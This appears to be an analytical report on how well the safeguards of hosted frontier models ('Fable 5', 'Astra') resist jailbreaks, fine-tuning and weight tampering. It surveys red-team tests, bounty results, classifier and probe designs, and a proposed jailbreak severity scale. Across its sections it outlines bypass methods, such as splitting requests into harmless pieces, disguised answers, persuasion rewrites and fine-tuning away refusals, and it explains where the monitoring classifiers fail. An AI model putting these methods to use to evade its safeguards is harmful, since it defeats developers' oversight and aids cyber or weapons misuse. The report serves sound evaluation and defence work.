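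Automation lets an attacker try many more wordings. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier misses 5% of an attacker's disguised requests and the strong model answers a fifth of those. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of success, and 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Those attempts would also trigger the classifier about 95 times. A developer that keeps and reviews records can easily notice an account with 95 blocked requests, so the attacker may need to spread the attempts over many accounts, which the account checks are supposed to make difficult.

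Real jailbreak attempts are not independent of one another. A hundred small variations on a wording the classifier recognises may all fail, while software that learns from its failures may do much better than blind repetition.

Little public evidence shows how much automation helps against Fable in particular. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have drawn sensitive information from Fable 5 with "sophisticated multi-agent prompting methods", but Anthropic denied that the hacker's posts demonstrated a jailbreak of its safety systems. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show how much of the result came from automation and how much from the hacker's own skill.

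### Fine-tuning services

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy without receiving its weights. A company might use this to teach a model its house style, but a malicious customer can use it to train the model to stop refusing requests.

Research cited in CTC Sentinel found that fine-tuning on ten examples, at a cost of a few dollars, was enough to remove the safety behaviour from a hosted commercial model. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reported that models had become no better at keeping their safety behaviour when fine-tuned in over a year, although they had become far more capable.

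The developer can screen the training examples, add safety examples during training, or test and repair the fine-tuned copy. None of these measures is foolproof. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists the reliable detection of disguised harmful examples among the unsolved problems of these services. However, the fine-tuned copy still runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can put the same classifiers in front of it and close the account. Fine-tuning of this kind defeats the model's refusals but does not, by itself, remove the safeguard that separates Fable from Mythos.

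Fine-tuning through a provider's own service is also becoming less available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company notified developers on 7 May 2026 of changes to the availability of its self-serve fine-tuning. The forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* reproduces an email saying OpenAI is winding the service down and that existing active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Neither source gives safety as the reason. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5's return lists its own apps, its developer platform and three cloud providers, and mentions no way for customers to fine-tune the model.

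### Attackers who hold the weights

Someone who has the model's weights can run it without a classifier, so they don't need to trick one. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial for such a user to disable. The user also avoids fallback, account checks and the developer's records. Only the safeguards inside the model remain, most commonly refusal training.

Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning are usually enough to undo a model's safeguards. Researchers who propose stronger defences often claim that theirs survive thousands of steps, but other teams that attack these defences find that they fail after far fewer. Even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, presumably on the modest-sized models that researchers usually test. CTC Sentinel cites work on a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, that cut its refusal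 rate to roughly 1% using a single graphics card and less than $200.

How much ability a model keeps after its safeguards are removed matters as much as the cost of removing them. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured both in Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards either by briefly retraining the models on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, or by directly editing the weights to suppress an internal signal associated with refusing. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%.

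Removing the safeguards hardly changed what the models knew. On a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, scores ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, with or without safeguards. But after retraining, scores on harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with larger models losing less. The direct edit caused almost no loss of quality.

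Dombrowski and colleagues multiply knowledge by compliance to estimate how dangerous a model is in practice. A model that gets 85% of the biology questions right and complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores about 0.04, and the same model at 95% compliance scores about 0.81. The measure is rough because the test offers four options per question, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would still score around 0.25 by guessing. Choosing the right option on a harmless question is also easier than giving someone a dangerous plan that works. The measure is better evidence that refusals were suppressing the model's knowledge than of how much harm the model could do.

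In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and how convincing they were. They counted only altered models that had lost at most a tenth of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Within that limit, tampering could push all 21 models above 0.74. In preliminary tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.93.

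These results are for a careful attacker, because Hossain and colleagues tried many settings for each method and kept the one that did the most harm within the limit. When they removed the limit, one model fell from 59% to 18% on the general test, which would leave it willing to help but much less useful. A model that passes the general test may still have lost a specialised skill such as writing exploits. Defensive training mostly failed, and the method that most reduced the worst harm score had already cut the model's general test score from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

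OpenAI also tested what gpt-oss could do without its safeguards before releasing the model's weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used extra training to bring refusals close to 0% while preserving the model's general ability. They then trained it further in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. Overall, the altered model was still less capable than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level. OpenAI had an interest in finding low risk because the tests contributed to its decision to release the model, but SecureBio, an outside organisation, helped run some of the biology tests and found the altered model about level with o3.

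Attackers need less skill than these experiments suggest, because once one person has altered a model, others can download it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Two such models in Hadley's pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Removing safeguards is less certain in the largest models, where it can damage performance, although researchers have done it with Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that current defences improve safety but do not remove the harmful knowledge a model gained in its original training. O'Brien and colleagues found that keeping that knowledge out of the training data holds up much longer.

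If an attacker has the weights, three of the five premises are therefore nearly certain: the attacker can bypass the safeguards, the bypass covers most subjects, and no developer can close an account or repair the copy. It remains uncertain whether the weights hold the dangerous ability and how much of it survives when the attacker alters them.

Ordinary users of Fable 5 or Astra can't do any of this, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights. Removing an open-weight model's refusals for $200 is evidence that refusal training is shallow, but it doesn't show whether the same person could get past Fable's classifiers. This would change if the weights leaked. A thief with Fable's weights would also have Mythos's, since they are identical, and would only need the hardware to run them and a way to remove the remaining refusals. A thief with Astra's weights would still lack the extra training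 that went into GPT-6 Cyber, though a group with enough money could attempt its own.

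## How well the safeguards of hosted models have held up

Refusal training fails against many kinds of attack, so the second premise, that an attacker can bypass the safeguards, depends mostly on the classifiers for a hosted model. No developer claims that its classifiers stop every attack, so the useful evidence is about how much skill and time an attacker needs to get past them and how much dangerous help the attacker then gets.

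### How the classifiers work

Anthropic calls its design Constitutional Classifiers, after a written list of rules (the constitution) for what a user may and may not ask for. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. That version's chemistry rules allow a model to explain high-school chemistry but not to help anyone purify restricted chemicals.

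The developers use the rules to produce training data. A helpful-only model writes example requests and answers for each allowed and forbidden category. The developers then create more examples by translating these, rewording them and combining them with known jailbreak techniques. They also add harmless conversations so that the classifiers don't learn to block everything that mentions a chemical. When a new danger appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new data.

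Anthropic fine-tuned two language models on this data. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate rises above a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack prototype safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The best attempt got six answers with about as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

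The researchers traced one seemingly successful report to a bug in the software around the output classifier. The classifier had flagged the answer, but the software then sent the user up to 128 more tokens. A real attacker could have exploited that bug as easily as a weakness in the classifier.

The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical system from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and tested it with automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The system refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. These increases were fairly modest, but the 3,000 hours of human attack were on the prototype, so the experiment doesn't show whether the practical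 system would have withstood the same attackers.

### The 2026 generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the input and output classifiers. Some attackers broke a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a longer text. Others got the model to answer in disguised terms that looked harmless without the question, which the output classifier wasn't given. Both kinds tended to make the model's answers worse, though by very different amounts.

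Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and the answer together. It was harder to fool than the two classifiers it replaced, but it needed 50% more computing because a larger model had to read every answer.

The next version used less compute by working in two stages. A lightweight classifier checked every conversation and passed only suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a more compute-intensive classifier. A false alarm at the first stage led to a second check rather than a refusal, so the first classifier could raise many false alarms without annoying users.

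In the newest version, the first stage is a probe that reads the protected model's own activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations from every layer of the model, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

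The system smooths the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, because reacting to single words would interrupt many harmless conversations. Only when the scores stay high does it send the conversation to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the second classifier. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier.

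Using the probe and the separate classifier together worked better than using either alone on a collection of about 7,000 earlier jailbreak attempts, because the two tended to make different mistakes. One plausible reason is that the probe uses the strong model's interpretation of a disguised request.

Cunningham and colleagues had human testers attack all four designs, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got more than five of the eight answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

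| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a second classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to jailbreak the newest design. They found only one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and no jailbreak got all eight questions answered. The system refuses about one request in 2,000. Since nearly all real traffic is harmless, most of those refusals are probably mistakes.

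Anthropic's classifiers have clearly become much cheaper, but it is much less certain that they have become more robust, because the evidence is a single jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. If the newest design were exactly as easy to break as the two-stage design before it, and every attempt had the same small chance of success, testers would find one jailbreak or none in that many attempts about 48% of the time. If it were as easy to break as the oldest design, they would do so about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests, which makes the results harder to compare. The newest classifiers are probably no weaker than the earlier ones, and may be stronger.

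A more serious limitation is that a bounty programme measures how well a system resists the people who join under the programme's rules, and the most capable attackers may not be among them. In 569,000 attempts, nobody in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered on the two-stage design without a probe. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

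### The UK AI Security Institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) probably has the most experienced outside attackers who publish their results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the technology news site UKTN (2025) covered in December, states that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards.

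Breaking the safeguards had come to take much more work, however. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

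The increase was very uneven. Davies, who leads the institute's red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses), said in December 2025 that his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biology but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Breaking recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. This unevenness explains much of the apparent disagreement about jailbreaks, because someone online can post an offensive answer soon after a model's launch while the company truthfully reports that its biology safeguards withstood long attacks.

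Newer figures suggest that the stronger protection now extends to hacking, at least at some companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the lab's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, much longer than the earlier 10 minutes, although the models and requests were different. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against deployed classifiers.

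Davies acknowledges that the hours needed to break a safeguard are only a rough measure of its strength. His team gets better at attacking over time, so if a new model takes as long to break as an old one, its safeguards may still be stronger. More importantly, the team spent the seven hours inventing an attack. The 10-minute result shows how quickly an expert can reuse a published attack if the developer hasn't yet fixed the weakness.

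### Tests of Fable 5

Anthropic said in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it expected the classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts.

AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions on topics such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack using software tools. The team could not reliably get it to complete a long task, but was still working on that when Anthropic released Fable 5.

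By Anthropic's own standard, the result is mixed. The safeguards against single answers failed within hours, while those against complete attacks held for the whole test, though the test was shorter than "several days" suggests. The institute cautions against comparing these times with its times for other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

Other testers attacked the same safeguards, or very similar ones, in the weeks around the launch.

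| Who attacked | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty programme | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two for single tasks |
| Private bounty programme | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | At least 10 days | One Firefox exploit, several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
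| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | Single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | 0% compliance |

The roughly 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak are impressive, but the model tested was Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on the same data. It believes the two systems are similar but acknowledges they are not identical. Both successful jailbreaks worked on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses, and each had to be adapted to its task.

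Far fewer people attacked Fable 5 itself, because Anthropic checked who they were and the private programme was short. If each of the 2,000 submissions had an independent chance of success, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.15%. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, although the developer would probably notice so many attempts.

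The rules of the bounty also made the attackers' work harder. Participants couldn't connect their own software to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's internal test removed both restrictions. Its automated attacker, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, could send the target up to 400 messages and go back whenever the safeguards stopped it. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. This is good evidence that Fable's safeguards are much stronger than those of earlier models, but weaker evidence of how well they would stop human experts, who may think of attacks that an automated attacker doesn't try.

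Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safeguards, got the furthest of the outside vendors. It found a way to make the protected Opus 4.8 exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. It had developed the method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It spent about five more days trying AISI's automated technique, which produced some single answers and a little progress on longer tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

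These results suggest that known jailbreaks copied from the internet did not get Fable 5 to help with hacking, but that a specialist team could develop a new one that worked at least partly. The second premise was therefore probably false for most would-be attackers when Fable 5 launched, though it was partly true for a small number of experts. These tests predate an extra classifier that Anthropic added later in June after a report from Amazon.

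### Tests of Fable 5.1

Anthropic repeated its automated test for Fable 5.1 with a revised set of tasks, which included ransomware, large-scale data theft and software that copies itself. It ran the test eight times per model and concluded that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. The testers tried to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. They didn't get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and they found no universal jailbreak.

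The testers did report 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one consisted of finding and repairing a vulnerability, which its rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational, and hidden the overall purpose. Four of these sessions ended with an exploit, but only because a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic therefore doesn't treat them as failures of the classifiers, and it expects that less capable models could produce similar results unaided. But an attacker with a working exploit wouldn't care which model had written which part.

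10a Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker, trained on a wide range of real techniques, to ask the model 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes. The attacker got useful information for none of the harmful questions and two of the others. Gray Swan also tested 24 separate scenarios with vulnerable code. It got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws, which Anthropic permits, but not to write a working exploit.

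These safeguards still block legitimate work. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 blocks significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. It also blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs without source code, because attackers do this more often than defenders, though some defenders need to do it too. A wider safety margin makes a classifier harder to fool but also blocks more honest users, so a good result against attackers means little without knowing how many honest users are blocked.

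### OpenAI's models and a comparison under equal conditions

Anthropic chose or paid for most of the tests of its own safeguards, although AISI worked at its own discretion. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published a more independent comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, in July 2026. Its researchers tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

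The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300. This supports Davies' observation that robustness depends on how much a company invests in its safeguards. It also means that strong safeguards on one model have a limited effect, because an attacker who fails against Fable can switch to another company's model if it has the ability the attacker needs.

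OpenAI also checks conversations in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In the biology safeguards they describe, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is related to biology. Only those that are go on to a second check, which uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage screens for signs of harm instead. A filter that only detects the subject may be harder to evade, but it sends many more harmless conversations to the second stage.

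These results are only indirect evidence about Astra, because AISI's six-hour jailbreak of ChatGPT and FAR.AI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol both came before OpenAI released Astra in September. Astra's "Critical" cyber rating gave OpenAI more reason to strengthen the safeguards and attackers more reason to try to break them. The earlier tests can't show which had the larger effect.

### An independent study with a less favourable result

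Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than Anthropic. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to cybersecurity. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks without a human expert.

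The study used four families of attack:

- **Tree search** tries several versions of a request, keeps the most promising and builds on them.
- **Iterative refinement** rewrites a request repeatedly in response to the model's refusals.
- **Persuasion** rewrites a request once, for example by appealing to authority, and doesn't adjust it afterwards.
- **Fixed disguises** apply a standard transformation to every request.

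Franco ran tree search and persuasion against all three models on the full set of requests. Tree search succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Persuasion succeeded on 3.0%, 0.4% and 7.6%, respectively. Franco tried fixed disguises only on the two older models, about 47,000 times each. They succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5.

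Franco counted an answer as a success only if at least four of five AI models, each from a different company, judged it harmful. This is stricter than relying on one judge, which can mistake a cooperative opening for a harmful answer. But the judges differed widely, with GPT-6 Astra Pro rating about 67% of the possible successes harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20%. Requiring all five to agree lowers the success rate for Fable 5.1 from 8.2% to 4.1%. The judges also saw only answers that an earlier automated check had flagged, so any harmful answers it missed were not counted.

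The results vary greatly by subject. The table combines tree search and persuasion, using Franco's counts.

| Subject of the request | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten categories | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Crime and economic offences | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Hate speech, harassment and discrimination | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
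| Physical harm | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Misinformation and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |

Attacks succeeded on 21.9% of requests to Opus 4.8 about developing exploits, but on none of the same requests to either Fable model. Fable 5.1 did worse on psychological manipulation, giving harmful answers to 45.6% of attempts.

Franco concludes that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". That is strong wording for success rates between 3% and 8%, but the attacks were cheap and needed no expert, and most successes came within one or two steps. An attacker who doesn't mind which forbidden request succeeds can also try many of them.

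### Why both results can be true

The two sets of tests mostly measured different safeguards. Anthropic tested whether attackers could get past Fable's classifiers to obtain hacking help. Most of Franco's requests were about subjects those classifiers don't cover, such as hate speech and fraud, where the main obstacle is the model's own refusal training. Only 4 of the 426 confirmed successes against Fable 5 in the table and 17 of the 1,282 against Fable 5.1 were about cybersecurity, compared with 134 of the 902 against Opus 4.8.

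Like Franco's results, Anthropic's own suggest that refusal training is less effective in Fable 5.1 than in Fable 5. Anthropic tested both models without its extra production safeguards or the instructions it adds in its own apps. Fable 5.1 responded acceptably to 94.7% of harmful requests, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. Anthropic's reviewers also found Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible to explanations that made a harmful request seem legitimate. This fits Franco's finding that persuasion worked much better on Fable 5.1, though part of that increase may be because a newer and possibly stronger model wrote the attacks.

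It is less clear whether Franco's cybersecurity attacks reached the classifiers. The study sent its requests to the hosted models through an outside gateway, and Franco notes that it did not model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring. Yet the attacks' very low success rates against both Fable models look like what the classifiers would produce. Fable 5 also returned nothing to about 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8, and a blocked request could look like an empty response to the attacking software. At least some classifiers were probably active, but ordinary refusals might account for part of the difference.

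If the classifiers were active, Franco's study is evidence that they work against hacking. If they weren't, we learn little about them from it, because the attacker never had to get past them. The study is consistent with Anthropic's results in either case.

The overall rate of 8.2% therefore overstates how often jailbreaks close the gap between Fable and Mythos. Hate speech and advice on fraud are not among the abilities Anthropic reserves for vetted users, so a jailbreak that produces them doesn't close that gap. The cybersecurity rates of 0.3% and 1.2% are much more relevant, but they count single harmful answers, and the judges rated only the text of each answer without testing whether any code in it worked. A jailbreak that gets single answers may not get a complete attack. AISI's team got single answers from Fable 5 within hours but still couldn't reliably get a complete attack after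 about two more days.

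## Narrow and universal jailbreaks

The third premise is that a jailbreak unblocks enough of the dangerous tasks to make the public version resemble the limited-access one. A vetted user with Red Team Access to Mythos can expect help with each step of an authorised attack, while someone who has tricked Fable into giving one forbidden answer may have nothing more than that answer. Testing the premise requires knowing which tasks count as dangerous and how many of them a given jailbreak unblocks.

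### Four classes of cyber request

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers were meant to block. It sorts requests into four classes by how dangerous they are likely to be.

| Class | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block, until Anthropic can better tell who is asking |
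| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic prohibits ransomware because it is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Exploits are harder to judge because professional testers routinely write them with the system owner's permission, and a classifier can't check whether someone has that permission.

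Searching for vulnerabilities falls into two of Anthropic's classes, high-risk if other widely available models would miss the flaw and low-risk if they would find it. The boundary therefore moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. The distinction is also hard for the classifier to apply, because it has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. Anthropic relaxed this part of the rules in September, when Fable 5.1 began to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

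The four classes do not cover cheating in games, bypassing CAPTCHAs or scams that involve no malware, so these are not part of the cyber gap between Fable and Mythos.

### Three kinds of jailbreak

Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how much harmful behaviour they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers only for requests inside the safety margin or, sometimes, ambiguous requests just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, such as writing exploits for one type of flaw. Anthropic considers these typically low to moderate in severity because an attacker can do only a little with them. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours, so the same technique might produce ransomware, an exploit and a way to evade antivirus software.

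At the end of June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor, including the Amazon finding that had led to the model's suspension.

The safety margin makes many bypasses harmless because a disguise can lower a harmful request's score without lowering it enough to get through. Suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, all the harmful ones score 70 or more, and an attacker has a disguise that lowers any request's score by 15 points. If the classifier blocks everything from 70 upwards, the disguise lets through harmful requests that would have scored between 70 and 85. If it blocks everything from 50 upwards, the disguise lets through only requests that would have scored between 50 and 65, none of which is harmful. In the second case, the attacker has still bypassed the classifier and can post a screenshot as evidence.

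The margin protects well against small errors by the classifier, so it works only against fairly weak disguises. A disguise that completely hides the meaning of a request may lower the score by 60 points, and honest users wouldn't tolerate a margin wide enough to stop it.

Definitions of a universal jailbreak also vary. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes one as a technique that reliably gets forbidden answers "regardless of the input prompt". FAR.AI compared four companies' models and, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cybersecurity. A technique that got seven of eight questions answered would meet FAR.AI's threshold but fall short of the full set that Anthropic's paid testers were trying for.

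The members of Project Glasswing received Mythos 5 with only its cyber safeguards lifted. A jailbreak that worked throughout cybersecurity would therefore come close to giving an attacker the same abilities, even if it failed in biology.

FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks by recombining publicly documented techniques and found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. An unsuccessful search with known techniques is therefore only moderate evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

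Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says Fable's safeguards are meant to make jailbreaks either narrow or, if universal, very expensive to produce. If the safeguards achieve this, the third premise is false for most attackers, even though the second premise, that someone can bypass the safeguards, is often true.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

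Three categories are too few to decide which reports are most urgent. Software security has a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws up to 10. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a draft equivalent for jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Glasswing. CJS scores each jailbreak on four axes.

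| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could get the same from existing tools | The output is at the level of an expert, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works from one prompt, on the first or second try |
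| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much expertise with language models the attacker needs to use the jailbreak. Capability gain also depends on how reliable the output is. If a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws and only three are real, finding those three still takes the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

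The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They can raise it, for example, if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to block the technique.

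The drawback of adding scores is that a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. For example, a famous prompt that reliably gets a model to explain an attack from a beginners' textbook would score high for being easy to use and easy to find, although it gives attackers nothing. Anthropic avoids this by ending the scoring when capability gain is zero and rating the jailbreak CJS-0. A zero on any other axis doesn't end the scoring, so a technique that works on only one vulnerability gets a zero for breadth but can still earn points elsewhere.

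Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while an example of SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input) from common tutorials is rated CJS-0. Of the two, only using the CJS-4 prompt seems much like having the limited-access version.

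### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic's most detailed example uses Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j, a program that keeps records for other software. The flaw let attackers run their own code on someone else's computer. According to IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?*, researchers at Alibaba discovered it on 24 November 2021, and it received the maximum CVSS severity score of 10. It became public on 9 December. ITPro's *Log4Shell* reported that the security company Check Point counted 40,000 attempted attacks in the first 12 hours and 830,000 after three days.

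Suppose a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, and no other tool or model could have. The attacker would have gained a way into widely used software, so capability gain would be high and the other axes would count too. Now suppose a jailbroken model produces the same finding today. Every scanner detects Log4Shell, so capability gain is zero, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The rating differs because of the other tools available, even though the model's output is the same.

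Grading the output this way is reasonable, but grading the technique is harder. A careful researcher will probably demonstrate a jailbreak on an old, well-known flaw to avoid endangering anyone. That demonstration deserves a zero, but the same technique might also get the model to find flaws that nobody knows about. Scoring the technique fairly requires trying it on harder tasks, and usually only the developer has the access and the incentive to do so.

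Other scores leave out the comparison with existing tools. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates a score out of 10 as

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

where *V* is the share of vendors affected, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt the technique, and *F* the fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95. Under this formula, a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell would score the same today as in 2021 if it worked equally well on the same models. That makes the formula a poor guide to uplift. But it does capture something that Anthropic's four axes omit, which is how many companies have to repair their safeguards.

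### The industry version and the problem of self-grading

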